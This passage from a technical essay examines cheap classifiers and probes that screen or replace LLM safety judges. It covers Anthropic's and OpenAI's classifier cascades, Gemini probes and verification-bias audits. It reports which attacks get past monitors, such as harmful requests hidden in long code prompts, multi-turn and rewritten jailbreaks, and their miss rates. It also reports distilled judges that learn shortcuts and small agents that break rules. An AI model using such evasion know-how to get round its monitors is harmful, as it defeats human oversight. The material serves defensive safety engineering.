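Pereira explains in *After It Works* that DoorDash also trains the classifier on the language model's judgments. This can reduce cost and delay over time. In a screening cascade, however, the language model judges only what the classifier has flagged. Training on these judgments can reduce false alarms, but they contain no examples of the violations the classifier missed, so the training data also needs to include some messages that the classifier released.

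### Why a screen can afford false alarms

At the low threshold, the classifier in the example wrongly flags 49,050 good answers a day, or 4.9%. If it blocked them, about one customer in twenty would lose a good answer. If it instead screens answers for the judge, each false alarm costs about 0.6 cents, or around $309 a day in total, and makes the customer wait about two more seconds.

The company can therefore set the classifier's threshold low enough to catch nearly every leak and leave the judge to clear most of the false alarms. A classifier that blocks by itself needs a much higher threshold, which in the example reduces the wrong blocks to 50 but lets 550 leaks through.

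Escalation still has to be fairly rare. Each extra 1% of traffic sent to the judge adds 1 unit to the average cost, and above 99% the cascade costs more than the judge alone. A weak classifier can escalate so many items that it saves little or nothing, even if it is nearly free to run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, reports a case in which the first judge did little better than chance, so a gate with a demanding quality target passed between 92.3% and 100% of items to the stronger judge.

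### Anthropic's cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade on live traffic in unusual detail. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic conversations generated from written rules about what is allowed. The study starts with a single large classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, that reads every response together with the user's prompt.

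The intermediate design put a smaller classifier, about a third of the cost, in front of an updated large one. The researchers set the two thresholds for different purposes. They made the first low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from earlier attempts to break the system. They set the second so that the large classifier would flag 0.1% of a public collection of chats if it worked alone. About 10% of live traffic reached the second stage. If the large classifier costs 1 per exchange, the average cost is

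1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The first stage accounts for 77% of that. Even if the small classifier had escalated nothing, the total would have fallen by less than a quarter, so any large further reduction had to come from reducing the first stage's share.

In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it guards. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Because the probe adds almost no compute, the design's average compute is close to 0.055 times that of running the second stage on all traffic, an eighth of the intermediate design's average.

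| System | Computing cost, previous generation = 100 | Share of live traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate checks on prompt and response | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One large classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

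The final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single large classifier. Only part of that saving comes from the cascade, because updating the large classifier and the software around it cut its compute to a third. The final system uses roughly one-fourteenth of the compute needed to run the updated classifier on everything. According to Anthropic, it adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

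The probe also has a vote on the cases it escalates. The final score is

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

where each z is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. Suppose the probe gives an exchange an 88% chance of being harmful (z = 2) and the large classifier gives it 5% (z = −3). The combined logit is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or about 44%. If the large classifier decided alone, it would almost certainly let the exchange through, whereas the combined score keeps it in doubt.

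Combining the probe with the large classifier works because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests, the probe's scores were less correlated with the large classifier's than the small classifier's were, even though the researchers trained all three on similar data. The probe and large classifier together did better than either one alone, and better than the small and large classifiers together. The researchers chose the weights on the same exchanges they used for scoring, which slightly inflates the combinations' results, but equal weights did nearly as well.

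Anthropic ran the final system in shadow mode on Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. The probe had escalated about 110 times as many. If the probe had blocked queries at the same threshold instead of escalating them, it would have refused one in eighteen.

The flag rate includes correct flags as well as false alarms, so the false-positive rate should be at most about 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for the first published version of the classifiers. The improvement over the systems in their table is smaller, and the intermediate cascade refused slightly less traffic than the final one.

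Flag rates don't measure how much harmful content gets through, so Anthropic had people try to break the system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an approach that worked on more than five of eight test questions. With only one success, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts. That range includes the previous generation's rate, so we can't be sure that the final system is harder to break than the others. More reassuringly, nobody in roughly 1,700 hours of testing found an approach that worked on all eight questions.

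### OpenAI's classifiers and reasoning model

OpenAI gives its first stage an easier task than its second. In biology, for example, a small classifier decides whether a conversation is about biology, and a reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then decides whether it breaks the policy. Because the small classifier only identifies the topic, OpenAI can change the rules for biology without retraining it, as long as the rules still concern the same subject.

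OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching experts' labels, and in October 2025 released two open versions of it, called gpt-oss-safeguard. When OpenAI launches a new product, it often starts with a strict policy and uses a lot of computing power on this reasoning, then adjusts the policy as it learns more about the risks. This helps explain why safety reasoning took up to 16% of computing power in some launches. Safety Reasoner checks images and Sora 2 videos step by step while the system generates them.

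OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user gets a reply immediately and the company can step in later if the model detects a problem. That makes sense when the harm builds up over a long conversation. It would not suit the privacy gate, because stepping in after a customer has seen somebody's address doesn't undo the disclosure.

The cheap classifier is sometimes more accurate than the judge. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and OpenAI suggests that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. If a company's classifier is better than its judge on a settled policy, escalating more cases to the judge could make the gate worse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that in Google DeepMind's cascades, sending more cases to the language model raised the error rate beyond a certain point.

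OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which a model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it matched the human labels on all of them. Even the best of these reasoning models, Safety Reasoner, did so on only 52.2% of cases, compared with 46.3% for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard and 43.2% for GPT-5. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies, because a single wrong label fails the whole case. For example, a model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten unrelated policies would score only 48%.

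For ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, OpenAI published separate results for the two stages:

| Stage | What it looks for | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Anything about biology | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning model | Dangerous help with biology | 0.838 | 0.647 |

OpenAI set the classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content, accepting lower precision. The two sensitivities come from different tests, so their product, 80%, is not a reliable estimate of how much dangerous content the system catches. The classifier's test set resembled ordinary traffic and had synthetic labels for whether the content was about biology. The reasoning model's test set consisted of difficult cases with expert labels, including some that an earlier version had missed. The classifier's score doesn't measure how often it recognises dangerous biology, which could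 be easier or harder to spot than biology in general.

It is better to test the whole cascade on one set of cases, as OpenAI has since done. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the two stages together caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult set. For two of the three GPT-5.6 models, the first stage now includes classifiers of the model's activations as well as of the text, and a flag from any of them sends the case to the reasoning model.

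Checks on the prompt and the response can miss many of the same cases. In cybersecurity, the system caught 74.9% of cases from the prompt and 79.8% from the response. If those misses were independent, checking both would miss only about 5% of cases. The overall figure implies that the system misses 19%, so the second check mostly catches cases the first has already caught.

OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for this system. It says the cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. It also says they can get in the way of harmless users, who can retry their prompts on a less capable model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two-stage design, so OpenAI has kept it through more than a year of new models.

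### Choosing the thresholds

A common way to set the two thresholds is to pick one cut-off and send the judge every case that scores within a fixed distance of it. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tried distances of 0.05 and 0.15. On four of five kinds of content, including personal data, the choice changed F1 by only a few thousandths. On toxic text, the cut-off was 0.15, so the wider band ran from 0 to 0.30. Harmless text usually scores in that range, so most cases went to the expensive model. The same could easily happen at the privacy gate, where nearly all answers are acceptable and the cut-off has to be low. The company should set each threshold separately, after checking how much of its traffic falls between the two.

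The share of cases that needs escalating also depends on how difficult they are. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a 147-million-parameter text encoder with an 8-billion-parameter guard model on a multilingual safety benchmark. Escalating 43% of prompts and 35% of responses to the larger model gave F1 scores for unsafe content of 0.77 on prompts and 0.65 on responses. Escalating 62% and 58% raised the scores to 0.81 and 0.70. Anthropic's probe escalates a far smaller share, but it runs on ordinary traffic, almost none of which is harmful. A company therefore can't use a benchmark full of hard cases to estimate what its judge will cost.

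Published savings often depend on thresholds that suit the test data unusually well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* credits *JEV-as-a-Judge*, which uses the two-threshold rule, with cutting costs by 70% to 80% while losing less than two points of accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a similar cascade more strictly. With thresholds chosen using the test answers, the cascade matched the best language-model judge on six datasets at 10% to 59% of its cost. The researchers then split each dataset in half fifty times, choosing the thresholds on one half and testing them on the other. The cascade still cost only 16% to 48% as much as the judge, but its accuracy was 0.2 to 1.8 points lower. That is a good trade for many purposes, but a company running a privacy gate, where only one answer in a thousand is a leak, would need to know whether the extra errors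 were misses or false alarms.

Small samples make the low threshold especially risky. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) reports that companies usually set cascade thresholds with few labelled cases, and that even a method designed to guarantee quality frequently missed its target. Suppose the privacy team sets the low threshold so that the classifier flags 95 of the 100 leaks in the gold set. Its true sensitivity could easily be 89%, which would mean releasing 110 leaks a day instead of 50. To be 95% confident that the classifier catches at least 95% of leaks like those in the gold set, the team would have to lower the threshold until it missed at most one of the 100. More answers would then go to the judge, but sending it another 10,000 a day would cost only about $63.

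## Where the cheap classifier departs from the judge

A threshold chosen on the gold set works only for leaks that resemble the ones in it. The judge depends less on that resemblance because it reads the policy along with each answer and learned from a wide range of text in pretraining. The classifier has only the patterns it learned from labelled examples. The two can agree on nearly every test case and still behave very differently when answers get longer, the policy changes or a new kind of leak appears.

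### Inputs unlike the training data

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, studies this problem using probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short prompts, and chose the thresholds on a separate validation set of short prompts.

The test sets deliberately differed from both. All the harmless short test prompts were about coding, while none of the harmless validation prompts were. The tests also included conversations that turned malicious over several turns, known tricks for getting past safeguards, attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, and prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. To make the long attacks, the researchers put a harmful request before, after or in the middle of a large amount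 of code.

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
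| Rolling-window probe (the researchers' choice) | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a written prompt | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 33.9% | 2.21% |

The last column combines all the tests, and wrongly flagging an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as missing an attack.

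The linear probe scores every token and takes the average. A 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt makes up 1/9,000 of that average, so it barely affects the score. The attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight, but it still averages over the whole prompt. It missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones, a gap that tests on short prompts could not have revealed.

The MultiMax design uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average. It caught nearly all the long attacks but also flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, because any one of a million tokens can trigger a false alarm. The rolling-window probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest-scoring window, so one odd token is less likely to trigger it. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources. AlphaEvolve, an automated search system, also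 tried about 2,500 designs. The best had a weighted error of 2.53%, but the search used some long prompts to compare designs, so this result is weaker evidence of how the design would perform on unfamiliar inputs.

In the full results, Flash and Pro did slightly better than the chosen probe, which beat only the smaller Flash Lite, although the researchers present their probes as more accurate than language models. The results do support their claim that the probes cost over 10,000 times less. The accuracy ranking depends on how much missed attacks count. When the researchers gave them a fifth of the weight, the chosen probe's error was 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. Neither ranking is secure, because the researchers trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation set. Another hundred could easily produce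 a better or worse probe, so the error bars are wide.

Combining the probe with Flash in a two-threshold cascade gave a lower error than either alone. The cascade deferred 8% of cases to Flash according to the main results, but about 3% according to an appendix. Even a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower error than Flash alone. But the error bars overlap for most of these comparisons, and the researchers used the test results to find the best settings, which probably makes the cascade look slightly better than it is.

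A language model isn't always more accurate than a probe on unfamiliar inputs. Flash missed about half as many multi-turn and rewritten attacks as the chosen probe, but it missed 8.7% of attacks that used known tricks, compared with the probe's 2.4%. Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks. When the researchers tested their designs on 12 public datasets, where the training and test cases came from the same source, the ordinary attention probe was among the best. Its failure on long prompts came from the change in inputs between training and testing, and a company could avoid it if it knew which changes to test for.

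For the privacy gate, the change might be a new assistant or a new feature that lets the assistant summarise a customer's whole order history. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that most judges trained on the responses of current models had trouble with responses from newer models, but found those from older models fairly easy. All the judges also lost some accuracy on questions they had not seen in training.

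The company can respond by training on more varied answers and testing each expected change separately. It can also add a fixed rule that sends certain answers to the judge whatever their score, such as answers in a language with few training examples or answers longer than any in the training data. If the rule covered 2% of traffic, it would cost about $126 a day. It would catch only the kinds of unfamiliar input that someone had anticipated, but it would not rely on the classifier to recognise them.

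### A policy that changes

If the company decides that a neighbour's order counts as private data, it can add a sentence to the judge's prompt the same day. The classifier will keep applying the old rule until the company retrains it on new labels. Collecting such labels from people used to take weeks or months, according to Willner's *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (2026).

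Distillation reduces this problem because the judge can relabel 200,000 answers for about $1,300. The company still has to retrain the classifier, have people relabel the affected gold cases, choose a new threshold and test the result. This much work is reasonable for a policy that changes twice a year but not for one that changes every week.

Another solution is a small model that reads the rule each time it runs. Willner co-founded Zentropi, which sells a service built on such a model, CoPE. He reports that CoPE has 9 billion parameters, matches GPT-4o at applying written policies and answers in under 200 milliseconds. In one trial, he took about an hour to produce a working filter for requests to undress real people in photographs. He had not tested it on a second set of examples and expected it to be less accurate there.

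Mistral, a French AI company, has published more evidence for a smaller model. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a classifier with 3 billion parameters that takes a yes-or-no question about a piece of content, such as whether it promotes violence. The model compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next word:

score = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

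where each z is the model's raw score for that word. It writes no reasoning, so each verdict takes a single step.

The researchers trained the model on the same text paired with different questions, so that its answers would depend on the question as well as the text. For example, a message that suggests setting fire to a house while people sleep is labelled "yes" for a question about physical violence and "no" for one about a related category that it doesn't fit. Of the about 54 million training examples, 4.4 million came from a language model that rewrote safe texts to fit one category but not a related one.

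On standard text tests, Shieldstral had an average F1 of 84.9%, the same as OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. On rules that differed from those in its training, Shieldstral scored 91.3%, while the OpenAI model scored 94.1%. These scores imply that Shieldstral made about one and a half times as many mistakes per violation caught as the OpenAI model.

A small model may not follow a new rule even when the rule is in its input. In a validation version of the unfamiliar-rules test, a model trained only on public datasets caught 46% of violations and had an F1 of 61.1%. Adding the generated examples to the training data raised F1 to 84.4%, and merging several trained versions raised it to 88.7%.

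The test of unfamiliar rules is in some ways easier than applying a real policy. Language models wrote and checked its cases, each rule is a single question, and 10 of the 12 broad subjects had rough counterparts in the training data. It mostly measures whether the model can apply a new rule to a familiar subject. The privacy policy has exceptions that depend on whose account is open, which need a separate test. Shieldstral also has 20 times as many parameters as the privacy classifier from Loiseau and colleagues, so the company would give up some of the savings to be able to edit the rule.

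### Learning a narrow version of the task

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four small judges built on open models from 2023. Three were trained on labels from GPT models. All four did well on their own test sets, and Prometheus matched the reference scores on its set more closely than GPT-4 did. But GPT-4 had also labelled that test set and one other, so high scores on those two mainly showed agreement with GPT-4.

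The small judges did much worse on other tasks. Prometheus, which had learned to score single answers, correctly chose the better of two answers 25% of the time on one test set. On pairs where the worse answer looked more polished, the four judges chose correctly in 17% to 47% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. The small judges also largely ignored new instructions, and two kept to their old output format when asked to give reasons before the verdict.

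Huang and colleagues concluded that this training had turned general language models into task-specific classifiers. To test this, they trained a text encoder about a twentieth the size of those models on the same data. It did about as well as the larger models on three of the four test sets. On the fourth, it agreed with the labels 32% of the time, compared with 47% for the larger models, possibly because many of the texts exceeded its 512-token limit. A privacy classifier with that limit would miss a leak near the end of a long answer.

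These models are old, and a narrow classifier is acceptable in a gate that has only one job. But the classifier must have learned that job, rather than something easier that gave the same answers in training. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) finds that standard distillation can teach a small model accidental patterns in the training data that don't hold in other data.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives an example with newer models, in which the judges had to find the step where an AI agent went wrong in a 30-step text game. The benchmark's creators had planted the errors by changing the agent's instructions at one step, and in 310 of 311 runs the agent's written reasoning happened to stop right after that step. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time.

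Xu and Gao trained two small models, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the benchmark's labels. The models scored 99.7% to 100% on new runs, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the faulty step, leaving the error unchanged, the smaller model lost 98 to 99 points and the larger lost 31 to 36. The trained models had learned to find where the reasoning stopped instead of finding mistakes, which wasn't apparent from their high scores. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no training on the benchmark, lost at most 9 points, as did a classifier that couldn't use this shortcut.

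The privacy gate could easily have the same problem. If nearly every answer from its test database of invented customers contains a leak, the classifier can learn to detect the database instead of the leak. The company should also collect acceptable answers that draw on the database. It can also use Xu and Gao's method of moving a known leak into an ordinary-looking answer and checking whether the score changes.

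Planted and natural violations also need separate results. On a second benchmark, a trained probe identified 78% of planted errors, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1. On errors that agents had made by themselves, the probe scored 31% and GPT-4.1 scored 55%. The two kinds of error came largely from different tasks, and among tasks of a single type, the gap between the probe's two scores was small enough that it could be due to chance. The cause of the gap is unclear, but whatever the cause, a company with mostly planted leaks in its gold set would have chosen the probe, which did worse than GPT-4.1 on natural errors.

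If a classifier's confidence shows which cases it is likely to get wrong, those cases can go to the judge instead. Huang and colleagues sent the half of cases with the lowest confidence to GPT-4, and average accuracy for one small judge rose from 70% to 78%, close to GPT-4's 79%. At the company's prices, however, a gate that escalates half its traffic would cost about $3,200 a day.

### Scores that are too certain

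A classifier that gives a leak a score near zero releases it without consulting the judge, so a cascade's performance is limited by how the classifier scores the cases it gets wrong. The usual measure of this problem is expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a guard model assigns 95% confidence to a group of verdicts and 80% of them are right, the gap is 15 points.

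*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models that check prompts or responses for harmful content. Several made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. On a set of prompts designed to get past safeguards, WildGuard reached an F1 of 93% with a calibration error of 35%, so a guard can classify well and still have misleading confidence scores. Calibration error also depended on which model had written the response. For the original Llama Guard, it ranged from 10.5% on Llama 2's responses to 49.4% on Solar's.

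Newer guards are still miscalibrated. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report an average calibration error of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate guards they tested. When they revealed prompts a little at a time, guards' scores often jumped to near certainty at a phrase such as "credit card details", whatever the context. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that rewording a text without changing its meaning also shifts the scores, and that smaller models are less consistent.

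Lek and colleagues propose a guard that hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The guard has to account for the whole text, not just one suspicious phrase. Its calibration error was 8.8%, which is better but still not good, and it normally needs six reconstructions for each verdict.

A cheap classifier's scores can be better calibrated than a judge's and easier to set a threshold on. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, the label-only guard had a calibration error of 4.3%, which fell to 1.5% after a simple adjustment. The guard that wrote out its reasoning put 99.8% of its scores at almost exactly 0 or 1. With false positives limited to 1%, it kept about a tenth of its sensitivity, because there were hardly any intermediate scores to use as a threshold.

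The simple adjustment is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant fitted on labelled cases. A leak with a logit of −6 has a score of 0.25%. Dividing by 2 gives a logit of −3 and a score of 4.7%, so a gate that escalates everything above 1% would now send it to the judge. But temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores. If the company had already chosen its threshold from labelled answers, it would move the threshold to match, and the same answers would go to the judge as before.

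Temperature scaling can't help the classifier catch an unfamiliar leak that scores below most acceptable answers, but changing the training might. *UniGuard* (2026) trains the model on the same case in several formats and penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, because a cascade or a reviewer can handle cases the model is unsure about.

### Fewer reasons to check

An LLM judge can output a reason for its decision, such as an address in the answer that wasn't on the customer's account. The classifier outputs only a score, such as 0.93, so when a customer appeals, the reviewer has to work out what might have triggered the score, and the customer has nothing specific to dispute.

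The judge's explanation may not be the real cause of its verdict, even if the judge writes it before deciding. The explanation is still useful because a reviewer can check whether it is true, for example by checking whether the address was on the account.

The company can recover some of this by sending appealed cases to the judge, which would cost about $3 a day for 500 appeals. The judge's explanation would apply to its own verdict, not the classifier's, but if the judge would have released the answer, a reviewer should look at the case quickly.

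One can also find out which words raised a classifier's score. Lek and colleagues hid words one at a time and measured the effect, then had the model replace the ones that raised the score most. A different guard model classified 60.7% of the rewritten prompts as safe, so the method often finds words that affect the classification, at least for another model. The company could do something similar with its text encoder by deleting one phrase at a time and scoring the answer again. A hundred such runs would cost about as much as one call to the judge. The result would show that the street name raised the score, but not whether the policy allowed the assistant to mention it.

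### Mistakes the judge can't reveal

The judge in the running example catches 900 of the day's 1,000 leaks. Suppose the classifier catches 880 of those and none of the 100 that the judge misses. If the company tests the classifier against the judge, it will measure the classifier's sensitivity as 880 out of 900, or 98%, when the true figure is 880 out of 1,000, or 88%. Running the judge on more of the classifier's decisions would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

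A distilled classifier is likely to repeat its judge's mistakes. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* compared small models that had learned from different teachers. When two teachers disagreed about whether to accept a particle jet that they should have rejected, a small model was more likely to accept it if its own teacher had. The small models' mistakes therefore came partly from their teachers, not only from the difficulty of the jets. Distillation also helped considerably, because the small models made far fewer mistakes on jets that their teacher had correctly rejected.

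The same thing can happen with policies. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) trained small agents on the actions of two larger ones. One of the larger agents tended to break a rule about restricted items after a run of correct actions. The training sets differed only in the actions. The small agents trained on that agent's actions often broke the rule too, while those trained on the other's never did.

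A classifier may inherit its teacher's weaknesses even if the teacher's wrong answers are removed from its training data. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025), small models learned mathematics from three larger ones, using only correct solutions. The small models did about equally well on ordinary problems, but those whose teacher was bad at recovering from a misleading start were also worse at it. A privacy classifier may inherit less, because a "block" or "allow" label carries much less of a teacher's habits than the full written solutions these models copied. Even so, correcting the flags that people reviewed won't necessarily remove the judge's blind spots.

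A second judge from another company can expose some of the errors that the classifier and the first judge share. Different models often make the same mistakes, though, so the company running the gate still needs human labels on answers that both the classifier and the first judge would release.

### When replacement is defensible

The classifier can reasonably take over from the judge if the policy is stable, the inputs are familiar, there are plenty of violations to test on and the company can undo the harm from a mistake.

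A policy is stable enough if the company has time to relabel, retrain and test between changes. For a rule that changes every month, a small model that reads the rule, or the judge itself, is a better choice. Inputs are familiar if the languages, lengths and subjects in live traffic also appear in the human-labelled test set, and if the same version of the assistant wrote the answers in both. Past results become less reliable when users have a reason to evade the gate, because they can keep trying until they find what a fixed gate misses.

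The number of violations in the test sample limits how low a miss rate the company can prove. By the earlier rule of thumb, a classifier must catch every one of about 300 violations to show that it misses no more than 1%. If 5% of traffic breaks the policy, a random sample of 6,000 cases contains about that many. At the privacy gate, the sample would need 300,000 answers. Planted leaks can supply some of the missing violations, but Xu and Gao's results are a good reason not to rely only on planted ones.

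Weaker evidence is acceptable when the harm from an error can be reversed. PayPal can rerun its classification of coding sessions if it finds an error, and a LinkedIn member who misses a job in one search may find it in another. The company running the gate can also send a wrongly blocked answer later, but it can't take back an address that a stranger has read. It therefore needs much stronger evidence to release an answer than to block one.

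Replacing the judge with the classifier is also reasonable when the classifier performs better, provided that the comparison used recent human labels and measured misses and false alarms separately. OpenAI has found that a classifier can outperform a judge.

The privacy gate doesn't meet these conditions, at least for home addresses. The screening cascade costs about $375 a day and the classifier alone costs $60, so replacing the judge completely would save only about $315 a day, and the company would lose the judge's second check. Full replacement makes more sense where even two seconds is too long to wait, or where the judge would have to run on another firm's computers.

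## Checking the classifier after it takes over

Suppose the company lets the classifier replace the judge anyway, perhaps because customers won't wait two seconds for an answer. The classifier blocks 1,600 answers a day, of which 800 are leaks and 800 are fine. It releases the other 998,400, which include the remaining 200 leaks.

As with the judge, appeals and spot checks start from what the gate blocked, so reviewers will hear about the 800 good answers it blocked but not the 200 leaks it let through. *QUEST* (2021), a simulation of content-moderation queues, mentions sending people a sample of flagged content as one way to validate classifiers. This measures precision well but can't reveal misses. The number of blocked answers doesn't help much either, because it falls both when leaks become rarer and when the classifier gets worse at catching them.

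### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors mostly do biopsies on patients whose screening test was abnormal, so a study that uses only the biopsied patients will contain few of the cancers that the test missed. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients:

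| | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsied 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and only 40 of the 400 with normal scans. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983 that scales each group up to its full size. Biopsies found cancer in 50 of the 75 patients with abnormal scans, so we would expect about 67 cancers among all 100. They found cancer in 5 of the 40 with normal scans, so we would expect 50 among all 400. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%, while specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

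In general,

corrected sensitivity = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀)

where n₁ is the number of flagged cases, p₁ is the share of checked flagged cases that are violations, and n₀ and p₀ are the same quantities for unflagged cases.

The correction can be large in real data too. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) applies it to a heart scan given to 2,688 patients, only 471 of whom went on to have the definitive test. The correction lowers the scan's estimated sensitivity from 97.5% to 81.9%.

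At the privacy gate, suppose people read all 1,600 blocked answers and a random 15,000 of the released ones, and find three leaks in the released sample. Counting only the answers they read, the classifier caught 800 of 803 leaks, or 99.6%. Scaled up to all released answers, the three leaks represent about 200 a day, so the sensitivity is 80%.

The formula assumes that, within each group, the checked cases resemble the unchecked ones. That may not hold for the heart patients, because doctors may have chosen whom to test partly from signs of disease that the data don't record. When Arifin and Yusof used a method that allows for this, the estimate dropped further, to 71%. At the gate, the assumption holds if software picks released answers to check at random, but not if the company relies on complaints. Precision can also be biased. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy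 studies*, it stays unbiased if selection for checking depends only on the test result, but not if other information about the patient affects the selection. A company would have this problem if it checked only the blocked answers that customers appealed.

A correct formula can still give an unstable answer, because the result depends on a handful of misses:

| Leaks found in 15,000 released answers | Estimated misses per day | Estimated sensitivity |
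|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 67 | 92% |
| 3 | 200 | 80% |
| 5 | 333 | 71% |
| 8 | 532 | 60% |

With three leaks found, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 58% to 95%. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published research. One study of a cervical cancer test found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have cut that to 70%. In a heart-scan study with 32 missed cases, changing the count to 25 or 40 moved the sensitivity by only about three percentage points. So the number of misses found matters more than the number of cases checked. To find 32 misses at the privacy gate, reviewers would have to read about 160,000 randomly chosen released answers.

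### How large a random audit has to be

About one released answer in 5,000 is a leak. If m is that share, the chance that a random audit of n answers finds no leaks is

(1 − m)ⁿ

| Released answers read | Chance of finding no leaks | Reading time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82% | 3 hours |
| 5,000 | 37% | 14 hours |
| 15,000 | 5% | 42 hours |

A team that reads 1,000 answers and finds nothing has therefore learned very little. Even the audit of 15,000 is only large enough to show that misses exist, not to estimate how common they are. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) calculates that estimating a rate of one in a thousand to within 20% of its true value takes about 96,000 random labels. By the same formula, the privacy gate would need about 480,000 labels, which would place the classifier's sensitivity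 between 77% and 83%.

The EU's Digital Services Act makes online platforms report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define accuracy, so Wei and colleagues examined what platforms should report. They built a crude ten-word filter that was nearly 95% accurate but caught only a third of the toxic comments. They therefore argue for reporting precision and sensitivity rather than accuracy. They also want the final labels to come from people, because a classifier's errors would bias the result.

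### Sampling where misses are more likely

Leaks that the classifier narrowly released should be easier to find than leaks in general. Suppose 20,000 of the released answers scored just below the threshold and contain 120 of the 200 missed leaks. Reviewers could read 5,000 of these answers and 10,000 of the other 978,400.

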